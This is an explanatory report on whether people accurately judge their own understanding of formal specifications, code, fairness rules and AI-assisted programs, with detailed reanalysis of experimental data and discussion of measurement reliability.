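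Even trained readers can have misconceptions that they are unlikely to notice by rereading. In a 2021 survey for *Little Tricky Logic*, half of the students wrongly treated "A until B" as true even if B never happens. Someone who believes this will reach the same wrong answer each time they check. Greenman and colleagues began this research after attending a talk in which a roboticist introducing linear temporal logic (LTL) made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted.

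People without training can also do well on simpler tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a system in which people use a form of LTL to search for particular behaviour by an agent, such as a simulated car. Participants with no training in logic were generally good at interpreting and writing these queries. But some did not understand the constraints on what the agent did between the start and end of a clip, and mostly ignored them.

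Siu and colleagues argue that their harder task is closer to practice, because someone responsible for a robot is more likely to review its rules than to go through its possible routes one by one. People do need to consider every plan if they are to make sure a robot is safe by reading its specification. But people who score low on this task may still understand what a formula requires in a particular situation.

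Prasad and colleagues built a tool, PICK, that uses this difference. Given several candidate formulas, it shows people concrete sequences that some of the formulas allow and others forbid. People accept or reject each sequence according to what they want the rule to do, and the tool eliminates the formulas that conflict with their choices. Fifty people recruited without regard to knowledge of LTL used it on three problems and arrived at the correct formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same problems 43% and 44% of the time. The comparison favours the tool, because its users had three to nine candidates to narrow down, one of them correct, while the trained people had to write a formula from scratch.

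### Untested claims of interpretability

Researchers often describe formal specifications as interpretable without testing whether people understand them. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers published between 2012 and 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 papers that claimed specifications were interpretable to people. Three cited social science research in support, and none had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the specifications. A single search will have missed some papers, but finding no such tests in 25 papers suggests that they were rare.

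The papers mostly seem to have meant that each symbol has a definite meaning and that the specification is reasonably short. Siu and colleagues quote this formula from one of them:

```
(A and B) or (not A and C)
A = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
C = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

A reader can easily translate the formula piece by piece without being able to picture the range of movements it allows. The formula holds if either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y falls below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491.

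Recent papers still make similar claims. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logics "compact and interpretable", while noting that people, especially non-experts, make errors when they write specifications in them. *SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating specifications of ordinary programs, includes a study in which 17 graduate students rated how much the specifications helped them understand what the programs do. The paper concludes that the specifications are "useful for human understanding", but the ratings show only how helpful the students thought they were.

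## How often do programmers claim understanding they lack, and how much of that is measurement error?

In an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, programmers who claimed to understand a piece of code failed a three-question test on it 29% of the time, or 75% of the time if passing required getting every question right. Careless mistakes by people who understood the code probably explain only a small part of the 29%. But three questions are too few to show which particular claims were false.

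### Claims that failed

The 63 participants were 38 bachelor's students, 9 master's students, 3 doctoral students and 13 professional developers. Each read up to eight of 50 Java methods, mostly 30 to 70 lines long, from systems such as a mail app and a database engine. They could look up other parts of the system and search the web. When they claimed to understand a method, the software hid it and showed them three questions about what a name in the code meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used an external component. This produced 444 evaluations, each one person's attempt at one method. Scalabrino and colleagues had run a smaller version in 2017, with 46 people and 324 evaluations.

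They defined their main measures as follows:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Perceived binary understandability | Whether the person claimed to understand the method |
| Actual understandability | The share of the three questions the person answered correctly, or zero if they said they could not understand the method |
| Actual binary understandability (50%) | Whether that share was above 50%, which means at least two right answers |
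| Binary deceptiveness (50%) | Whether the person claimed to understand the method but got fewer than two answers right |

De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, later reanalysed the data and gave totals for 440 evaluations. In 136 of these, the person said they could not understand the method. The totals imply these results for the other 304:

| Right answers | Claims | Share of claims |
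|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77 | 25% |
| 2 | 138 | 45% |
| 1 | 72 | 24% |
| 0 | 17 | 6% |

At the 50% mark, 89 of the 304 claims (29%) failed. De Silva and colleagues added a stricter measure requiring three correct answers, which 227 claims (75%) failed. The paper by Scalabrino and colleagues implies a lower rate of about 20%, because it counts deceptive cases as a share of all evaluations, including those in which the programmer didn't claim to understand the code.

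It isn't obvious which pass mark is fairer. Scalabrino and colleagues told participants to "fully understand" each method and write that full understanding requires knowing all three answers, which favours the stricter mark. But someone who pressed "I understood the method" after two minutes may only have meant that they grasped what it was for.

Some failures may not reflect a false belief. Participants answered from memory, so they could have understood a detail and then forgotten it. Some may also not have tried very hard. The time they took before claiming to understand a method ranged from 3 seconds, which is too short to read 30 lines of unfamiliar Java, to 27 minutes.

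Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. Participants had spent a long time on one of these methods, and two had wrongly claimed to understand it. Three of the five developers said they understood it, but when asked for a precise description, one of the three realised he didn't know why it contained a loop. Another developer called the hardest method understandable although he had only roughly understood it, explaining that he would need more time because he didn't know the system. He was describing the code and what he could eventually do with it, so it would be unfair to count his answer as a false claim about his own understanding.

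### People who said they did not understand

Because the software gave the questions only to people who claimed to understand, nobody knows how the other 136 evaluations would have turned out. Two very different possibilities fit the data equally well:

- All 136 would have failed. People would then have been right whenever they said they did not understand, and every error would have been an overclaim.
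- The 136 would have passed as often as the claims did, which was 71% of the time. There would then have been about 96 underclaims, more than the 89 overclaims, and a person's claim would have said nothing about whether they would pass.

The scoring rule hides this gap. Anyone who said they could not understand a method received an actual understandability of zero, as if they had answered all three questions wrong. Across the 440 evaluations, the correlation between claims and these scores would be 0.78, mostly because of the automatic zeros. This is not strong evidence that programmers know what they understand, because the correlation would be the same whether the 136 people who said they could not understand knew nothing or could have answered every question.

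The rule also penalises cautious programmers. Suppose two programmers understand a method equally well and would each get two answers right. The one who presses "I understood the method" scores 67%, and the one who presses "I cannot understand the method" scores zero. Scores for "actual" understanding therefore partly measure how willing people are to say they understood.

### What a pass mark does to honest claims

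A short test will sometimes fail people who understand the code. If someone understands a method well enough to answer each of three questions correctly 90% of the time, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The chance of getting exactly two right is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24%, so the chance of getting at least two right is 97%.

| Chance of answering each question correctly | Passes if all three must be right | Passes if two must be right |
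|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 80% | 51% | 90% |
| 60% | 22% | 65% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 22% |

Some of these failures could have been slips by people who understood the code. If all 304 claims had come from people with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 9 would have failed the two-out-of-three mark and about 82 the three-out-of-three mark. The actual numbers were 89 and 227, so slips at this rate would account for about a tenth of the failures at the lower mark and a little over a third at the higher one. If the chance were only 80%, slips would account for about 32 of the 89 failures at the lower mark.

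Luck can also help people pass. Someone with only a 50% chance of answering each question correctly will get at least two out of three right half the time, so some of the 215 claims that passed were probably no better founded than some that failed.

People who claimed to understand a method answered 63.5% of the questions correctly on average. If every one of them had exactly that chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce almost exactly the results observed. The next table shows the results expected under that assumption.

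| Right answers | Expected if all claims were equal | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 77 |
| 2 | 134 | 138 |
| 1 | 77 | 72 |
| 0 | 15 | 17 |

This means that the scores can't be used to distinguish 89 people who were deceived from 215 who were not. They fit just as well with 304 claims by people who each understood about two-thirds of what the questions covered. But this doesn't prove that everyone understood equally well. If some questions were much harder than others, that would narrow the spread of scores and could offset real differences between people.

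Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so a large group that understood nearly everything would not average 63.5% by luck alone. Either many people claimed to understand more than they did, or the questions tested things that people reasonably didn't count as part of understanding the method.

### Unreliable measures weaken correlations

Luck also affects studies that correlate ratings with test scores. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to chance. A reliability of 1 means there is no chance variation, and 0 means there is nothing else. When two measures each contain random error, the correlation between them is smaller than the true one:

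```
observed correlation = true correlation
                     × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores)
```

Suppose people's sense of their own understanding has a true correlation of 0.8 with their actual understanding, and both their self-ratings and their test scores have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.4. If the reliability of the test scores were only 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.25, which is close to the typical figure for readers of ordinary prose. A researcher who took 0.25 as the true correlation would conclude that people have little idea what they understand, even though most of the gap between 0.25 and a perfect correlation came from unreliable measures.

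Adding questions makes a comprehension test more reliable if the new questions are as good as the old ones. By a standard formula, tripling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises its reliability to 0.75. In the example, this would raise the observed correlation from 0.4 to 0.49. Even an unlimited number of good questions could raise it only to about 0.57 unless the ratings improved as well. A single button press to report understanding is a particularly poor measure in this respect, because researchers can't estimate its reliability unless they ask the same person again or ask in several ways.

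The formula corrects only for random error, so it doesn't remove a general tendency to be overconfident. It can also be misused, because a researcher who guesses a low enough reliability can make a small observed correlation as large as they like.

A comprehension test's reliability depends on the kind of question as well as the number. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan and Chaparro (2026) collected 14 measures of comprehension from 44 students, all on the same eight pieces of code. They concluded from their correlation analysis that measures based on input-output questions, and those that used response time instead of accuracy, were especially reliable, while questions about syntax were especially unreliable. A test can give consistent results without measuring whether someone understands the program's purpose.

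### Can the code predict either kind of understanding?

Scalabrino and colleagues looked for a formula to measure how understandable a piece of code is. They tried 121 metrics, of which 105 described the code (such as its length, line width and nesting), 11 described its documentation, and 5 described the developer's experience or the popularity of the libraries used. None had more than a weak correlation with people's claims or their test scores. After removing metrics that largely duplicated one another, they found that 51 of the remaining 73 had no correlation above 0.1 with any measure of understanding.

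Even the strongest correlations were small. People were slightly less likely to claim understanding when a method had very long lines (−0.13), and slightly more likely to when they had more Java experience (0.13). Experience had the same correlation with test scores, but that may be partly because less experienced people more often pressed "I cannot understand the method", which automatically scored zero. Textual coherence, a measure of how well the wording of different parts of a method fits together, had the strongest correlation with test scores (−0.16). More coherent code went with slightly lower scores, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

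Some of the weak correlations were probably due to chance. In the 2017 study, ten metrics were weakly correlated with the time people took before claiming to understand a method. After Scalabrino and colleagues added 120 evaluations, only one of the correlations with time was still above 0.1.

Readability formulas did no better. In the 2017 study, everyone who read one method from Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, claimed to understand it, and on average they got at least two of the three questions right. But the same researchers' own readability formula gave the method a score of 0.14, which they interpret as unreadable.

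Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the 2017 data, combining the metrics in a single statistical model instead of testing them one at a time, and got somewhat more encouraging results. Given one case in which a person passed the test and one in which a person did not, their model would rank the two correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scalabrino and colleagues then tried several kinds of model on their larger dataset and raised this to 72%. Even so, their best model misclassified a third of the cases, and their predictions of a person's score were off by about one question out of three. Combined metrics therefore do have some predictive value, which the original analysis had not found, but too little for a tool that developers could rely on.

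The predictions are poor partly because people differ. Test scores varied slightly more between people who read the same method (a variance of 0.13) than between methods read by the same person (0.12). This is weak evidence that understanding depends more on the reader than on the code, because luck contributes to both figures. Someone with a 60% chance of answering each of three questions correctly would have a variance of 0.08 from luck alone.

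De Silva and colleagues argue that noise in the data is the main problem. Test questions may cover only part of what there is to understand, ratings are subjective, and participants have different backgrounds. A model trained to predict such measurements may learn accidental patterns. They therefore trained models on the simpler task of predicting which of two pieces of code people would find easier. They used the evaluations from Scalabrino and colleagues and 12,100 readability ratings by 121 students.

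Models that predicted the understandability of a single piece of code often did worse than simple strategies such as always guessing the most common answer, though the best did 33% better. Models that compared two pieces of code did up to 138% better than such strategies when they used average results across readers, and up to 75% better when they predicted the judgements of individual developers.

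Comparing two ratings from the same reader should remove that reader's consistent bias. If a strict reader rates everything two points too low, the difference between the two ratings is still correct. But if each score is partly luck, the difference contains the luck from both. Averaging over several readers reduces luck, which may be why the models did better with averages than with individuals.

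Noise may not fully explain the improvement, though. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure noise directly and that other factors could have affected the comparison. One possible factor is the way they built the pairs. They made 2,500 ordered pairs from 50 methods, so each pair appeared in both orders, and split the pairs at random into training and test data. A model could therefore be trained on method A compared with method B and tested on B compared with A, and it might do well by memorizing individual methods without learning what makes code easy to understand.

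### When the averages run the other way

Ratings and scores can also seem unrelated when there is no random error at all. In the earlier example of six people who read a policy as text or as a tree, ratings matched scores perfectly within each format, but the correlation across all six was −0.2. More questions would not fix this, and neither would more participants. The researcher has to compare each person with the average for the format they read, as in the last two columns here:

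| Format | Clarity rating (of 7) | Test score (of 10) | Rating minus format average | Score minus format average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Text | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Text | 7 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| Tree | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Tree | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 5 | 8 | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns match exactly, so the correlation between them is a perfect 1.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Ratings predict scores within each format, so someone who looked only at that relationship might choose the format with the higher average rating, even though people understood it less well.

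### Fairness rules

People's ratings of their own understanding sometimes follow their test scores. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked 147 members of the public to apply a rule for making fair decisions. In one version, a manager had to offer jobs to men and women in the same proportions as they had applied. If 100 women and 200 men applied and the manager hired 10 women, the rule would require hiring 20 men. Participants answered nine questions about what the rule required or allowed, and could see the rule as they answered. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident I know how to apply the award rule described above".

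More confident people tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39. The scores had a reliability of 0.71, estimated from how consistently people answered different questions. Correcting for measurement error in the scores alone would raise the correlation to 0.46, and correcting for error in the confidence rating too would raise it further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that ratings of code written with AI can also correlate with scores.

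There are two plausible reasons why these ratings reflected test performance better than many others. First, the statement participants rated was about applying the rule, which most of the test required, whereas ratings of clarity or usefulness measure something else. Second, participants rated themselves after answering the questions, so they had some experience of how hard the rule was to apply.

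But in a second study, Saha and colleagues gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules, with the same questions and the same confidence statement, and found no relationship between confidence and scores. The new rules were harder. One required the manager to reject qualified men and qualified women at equal rates, and several participants wrote that they didn't see why the manager would reject qualified people at all.

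Unreliable scores can explain only part of the change. Estimated reliability fell from 0.71 to 0.38 for the full test and ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for the individual rules. If nothing else had changed, the fall to 0.38 would have reduced the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.29, and a study of 349 people would almost certainly have detected a correlation of that size. Saha and colleagues also dropped the worst questions for each rule before comparing scores with confidence, which should have made the scores more reliable.

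Differences between the rules can't fully explain it either. They could have hidden a correlation if rules with higher average ratings had lower average scores, as in the example of the text and the tree. But after allowing for education, average scores differed by at most 11 percentage points between rules, while the standard deviation of individual scores was 22 points. Differences that small could have hidden some of a correlation of 0.29, but not all of it.

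The test still worked to some extent. People who could explain their rule correctly in their own words scored 83% on average, compared with 52% for people whose explanations were wrong. The confidence ratings were probably the bigger problem. The typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but the average score was only 53%. Most questions had two possible answers, so people who guessed every answer would have scored about 40%.

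## Do people judge their understanding correctly when AI wrote the code?

People judge their understanding correctly up to a point. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, those who rated their understanding of AI-assisted code higher tended to do better when tested on it. But they were less reliable at noticing how much difference the AI had made, and many preferred the tool that left them understanding less.

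Someone who writes a program has to decide what each line does. Someone who asks an AI for it can submit a working program without reading it, so working code is no longer good evidence that the person who submitted it understands it. Five recent experiments measured both what people understood after using AI and how they felt about it:

- In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had students build a small web game with one of two AI tools.
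- Oertel and colleagues had people write short Java programs with and without AI, then look for faults in them.
- Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in an experiment separate from their literature review, had students add features to an existing web application.
- Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar library.
- White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had students read code with an AI to explain it.

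| Experiment | Participants | AI tool | Test | What people rated | Relation between ratings and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(Im)Paired Programming* | 54 students | GPT-4.1, as an agent or a restricted chatbot | Questions about their own code, then extending it | Their understanding, and how easily they could extend the code | Higher ratings went with higher scores |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Qwen3-32B chat | Finding planted faults | Their understanding of each program | Higher ratings went with faster detection |
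| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Questions about the codebase | Whether Copilot had helped them understand | Not reported |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | GPT-4o chat | Quiz on the library | How much they had learned | Not reported for individuals |
| White and colleagues | 20 students | Gemini chat | Questions about each program | Workload and difficulty | No rating of understanding |

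### What the tests found

Balepur and colleagues asked their students to program a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, with each player placing two symbols per turn. One group of 27 used a coding agent, which edited their files directly. The other 27 used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines. Nobody told the students that a test would follow.

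Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function was for and what would happen if someone changed a particular line. They then had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone could use only the restricted chatbot for this second task.

The agent group finished the original game faster and met more of its requirements. But they answered about 67% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 84% in the chatbot group. The groups did about equally well at extending the game. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent users' better starting code offset their weaker understanding of it.

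Oertel and colleagues tested each participant under three conditions, using small problems such as turning percentages into grades or calculating an invoice. Participants solved one problem without AI and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers rotated the problems among the conditions and checked that each solution passed a set of tests. They then planted errors in both of the participant's programs and in a program the participant had never seen, which solved the third problem.

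| Code | Faults found | Average time on the search | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| AI-assisted | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

People were somewhat worse at finding faults in AI-assisted code than in code they wrote alone, partly because they remembered less of it. They were still much faster with it than with code they had never seen, so working with the AI had taught them something about the program.

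Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library instead of a particular program. Their participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half had access to a chat assistant that could produce complete solutions. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI. Yet participants knew a quiz was coming, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work.

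The other two experiments found no clear effect on comprehension. Qiao and colleagues gave their students a 3,818-line sports application. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with Copilot, up from 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase before using it. That should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss caused by Copilot. In the experiment by White and colleagues, average quiz scores were 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, too near the maximum to reveal much.

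How people used the AI may matter as much as whether they used it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four participants who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. In the web-game experiment, the six students who accepted the agent's edits just by sending another prompt averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while the seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%. Qiao and colleagues found that students with higher comprehension scores looked back at code an average of 10.8 times after writing it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. These groups are small. People also chose their own way of working, so the differences may only reflect stronger programmers checking more.

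### Do higher ratings go with better understanding?

Balepur and colleagues asked students to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they understood how their code worked and that they could easily extend it. The researchers then converted the ratings and test scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to each pair of measures.

| Rating | Test | Slope | Adjusted R² |
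|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the code | Comprehension questions | 0.47 ± 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Ease of extending the code | Extension task | 0.69 ± 0.37 | 0.20 |

One step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of its range, so a slope of 0.47 means that students who rated their understanding one step higher scored about 12 percentage points higher, or one to two more questions out of 12. For the extension task, the difference was about 17 points. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores that the ratings account for. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.58 and 0.47, well above the typical correlation for readers of ordinary prose.

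The first correlation may be inflated because the analysis pooled the two groups. Agent users rated their understanding lower and also scored lower, which would produce a correlation across the whole sample even if nobody could judge their understanding relative to others in their own group. In the earlier example of the text and the tree, pooling had the opposite effect and hid a relationship.

Pooling the two groups is unlikely to explain the whole correlation between ratings and scores. If the groups differed by one standard deviation on both measures, that difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.2. Ratings and scores would still need a correlation of about 0.48 within each group to reach 0.58 overall. Pooling also can't explain the correlation for the extension task, because the two groups did about equally well on it.

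Another possibility is that students were rating their general ability rather than their understanding of this particular program. Those who did better on an initial quiz about web programming also understood their code better, whichever tool they used. A student who knows they are good at web programming could therefore rate their understanding highly without thinking much about the code, and would usually be right.

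Oertel and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by adjusting for how participants rated their general programming ability. Participants rated their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5 before learning they would have to search for faults. Each additional point was associated with 19.6% less time per fault.

That estimate is imprecise, since the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%. General ability also predicted speed better than understanding of the particular program did. Each extra point on the general ability scale was associated with 34% less time per fault.

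The analysis also doesn't separate two skills people might have. People who give high ratings may be faster than people who give low ones, or each person may be faster with whichever of their two programs they rated higher. Only the second pattern would mean that people can tell which of their own programs they understand better, which is the more useful skill for someone deciding whether to reread AI-written code before relying on it.

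### Do people notice the difference AI makes?

Someone could know they understand a program better than most people would, but not notice that they understand it less well than if they had written it themselves. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues tests this best, because the same 33 people rated both a self-written and an AI-assisted program.

| Rating | Self-written program | AI-assisted program |
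|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 24 people | 17 people |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 1 |

The average ratings were 4.7 for self-written code and 4.3 for AI-assisted code, which matches the order of the test results. But of the 33 people, 18 gave both programs the same rating. Of the rest, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. If people had no tendency either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the group as a whole did notice a difference.

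Some of the 18 people who gave equal ratings may have understood both programs equally well, since the programs were short. The paper doesn't report how these 18 did in the search for faults. The totals in the table also imply that at least eight people gave both programs the highest rating, which left them no way to express a difference. Asking them which program they understood better would have avoided this problem.

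The same people sounded much surer about AI-written code in general. In interviews after the test, all of them agreed that they don't usually understand generated code as well as code they write themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since they had already been told the purpose of the experiment. But the two answers are compatible, because a person can believe that AI-written code is generally harder to understand and still think they understood the code in the test.

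General beliefs of this kind can also mislead people. One participant argued that human-written code is easier to follow, but an AI had also written the program they gave as an example. This was the unseen program, which they had found easier to understand than their own AI-assisted one.

In the experiments with separate groups, each person rated only one condition, so only the group averages can show whether ratings reflect the effect of AI. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, in line with their lower scores. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people without AI reported learning more and scored higher on the quiz, but both groups found the quiz about equally challenging. The difficulty ratings alone would not have revealed that the AI group had learned less.

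Shen and Tamkin collected these ratings after the quiz, so taking it may have made people realize how little they had learned. Some AI users wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had "a lot of gaps" in their understanding, but they might have been less aware of this before the quiz.

Most students in the experiment by Qiao and colleagues were also realistic about how much Copilot had helped them. Ten of the 15 reported that it had not helped them understand the application. One of the others, who passed all 13 automated tests with Copilot but scored only 5 on the comprehension questions, reported that it had helped "just a little bit, not much". The paper doesn't report whether the students who found Copilot helpful understood the code better than the rest, so these comments can't show how well individuals judged themselves.

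People can also fail to notice when AI has helped them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on learning outside programming, students who could use AI while studying later scored higher on a test but did not rate their own knowledge higher. The estimated gain was 10.4 percentage points for students who actually used AI. Students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may account for some of the gain, although a smaller gain remained a week later.

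In the coding experiments that collected ratings of understanding or learning, the group with the lower average rating also scored lower on the comprehension test. The ratings were less informative about individuals' scores, and they gave little indication of how far apart the groups scored.

### Working harder without noticing

White and colleagues compared how hard 20 students were working with how hard the students thought they were working. Each student read six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines and could use Gemini for three of them. The researchers had written the code themselves, so Gemini's role was only to explain it.

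To measure workload, the researchers attached a small motor to each student's arm or shoulder. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and students pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. Typing a question to the AI could also have delayed the button press, so the researchers excluded those periods.

Students' reaction times were 11.2% longer when they had AI. The difference was largest while they were reading (12.7%), but their reaction times were still 6.9% longer in the quiz afterwards, when they could no longer use the AI. White and colleagues suggest that students were slower because they had to follow the code and check the AI's explanation of it at the same time. They also suggest that the AI left students with a weaker grasp of the code, so the quiz took more effort, although quiz scores didn't differ.

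After each quiz, students completed two questionnaires about workload and difficulty. Neither showed a significant effect of AI. White and colleagues conclude that students misjudged how much effort they were making.

This result is about effort. Nobody asked the students how well they understood the code, so the experiment can't show that they overestimated their understanding. People can work harder than they realise and still judge their understanding correctly.

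The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, even for effort. The students reported that the work felt about the same with AI, not easier. The researchers also had 8,048 reaction times but at most 120 completed copies of each questionnaire, so they could detect a much smaller change in reaction times than in ratings.

About a quarter of the students relied mainly on the AI's explanations rather than the code, and one reported having "almost exclusively read the LLM output". Another found that the AI's long explanations took more time to read and left out important information. Comparing students' ratings of their own understanding with their scores would have been most interesting for those who relied on the explanations.

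### Preferring the tool that teaches less

The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* preferred the agent to the chatbot, even though those who used the agent rated their understanding lower. When asked about future tasks, the chatbot group gave the agent an average of 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, and switching between the two 4.1.

The usefulness ratings in the self-driving car experiment don't show whether people knew they understood the text less well than the tree. Balepur and colleagues asked about understanding and preference separately. Their results suggest that people can recognise that they understand less and accept this to finish faster.

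Such a choice can be reasonable. The agent users built a better game in less time, and they extended it about as well as the chatbot users extended theirs. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, which used small programs, AI saved about ten minutes of programming on average, and people spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. But they also missed more faults, which could matter far more than ten minutes in a program that people depend on.

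Oertel and colleagues' participants often made this distinction themselves. In the interviews, 11 were more comfortable giving AI tasks that were simple, easy to check or not critical. Seven avoided AI for their own hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something. But ten admitted they had checked the generated code in the experiment only superficially, including one who had stopped once the tests passed and called the rest a problem for "my future self". One student in the web-game experiment rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing this habit would be "detrimental in the long run".

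Students may also have preferred the agent partly because Balepur and colleagues had restricted the chatbot so that students would write the code themselves. One student called the chatbot "totally useless". A chatbot that could see students' files and give longer answers might have been rated higher. The chatbot group also never used the agent during the experiment, so their opinion of it came from experience elsewhere or from expectations.

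### Small samples and older models

These experiments were small, with 15 to 54 participants each. Samples of this size can reveal large differences in comprehension, but little about how accurately particular kinds of people judge themselves. In three of the five experiments all the participants were students, and Oertel and colleagues included students alongside professional developers. Shen and Tamkin recruited mostly professional or freelance programmers, but these participants had no reason to care about the library after the experiment. A developer who will maintain a program for years has more reason to find out whether they understand it.

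The programs were also small. Someone can read a single Java method from beginning to end and notice which parts they can't explain, but in a large system they may not know which parts they haven't seen. Three participants in Oertel and colleagues' study thought they understood generated code of this size almost as well as their own, but expected the difference to grow with larger tasks.

In the three experiments where a specific AI model is named, the model was more than a year old. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3-32B failed to solve Oertel and colleagues' grading problem at the first attempt in all ten of their trials, so participants who received that problem with AI would usually have had to work out what was wrong, or at least ask again.

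A stronger model could change the results in either direction. Oertel and colleagues point out that people might engage less with code that works immediately, or might find the code easier to follow if it is closer to what they expected. Shen and Tamkin expect people to know less when agents do more of the work.

Better models could also make it harder for people to judge their own understanding. Programmers learn from error messages that they have misunderstood something. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the typical participant got three errors without AI and one with it. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants believed that their mistakes while programming had later helped them find the planted faults. If a tool produces working code on the first attempt, its user gets fewer of these warnings. None of the five experiments tested whether this makes people more likely to overestimate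 what they understand.

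## Why can a program feel clearer or harder than it proves to be?

A program can feel clearer than it proves to be because readers often judge their understanding by whether they know its purpose, find it easy to read or recognise the kind of program, rather than by whether they can work out what it will do. Ugly or unfamiliar code can feel harder than it proves to be because it is unpleasant to read, though readers can often still trace it line by line. Hints about difficulty can also change readers' ratings. Experiments on code directly support the claims about unfamiliar code and hints. The evidence about purpose and ease of reading comes mostly from studies of household devices, prose and videos, and may apply less to programs because a reader can check a prediction against the code.

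### Knowing what something does without knowing how

Most people know what a zip does, and many believe they know how it works until they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, in a series of experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then went through five steps:

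1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. The psychologist Steven Sloman, interviewed by Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, says the first ratings were only around the middle of the scale.

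Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that psychologists have proposed:

- People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen.
- They can name the main parts of something and take this for knowing how the parts work.
- They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain.
- They rarely practise giving explanations.

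Everyday language may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who rate how well they understand a device may similarly be answering the easier question of whether they know what it does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also credit themselves with knowledge they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI.

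When the reader called the driving program "clear", they may have meant only that they knew it overtakes slow cars when it can, which is true. Asking them to write out which line causes each movement, from meeting a slow car to driving on an open road, might expose the mistake, because no line moves the car to the right. But some of the proposed causes don't apply well to a program this short, because it has few hidden parts and the reader has nothing to remember while the code is in view.

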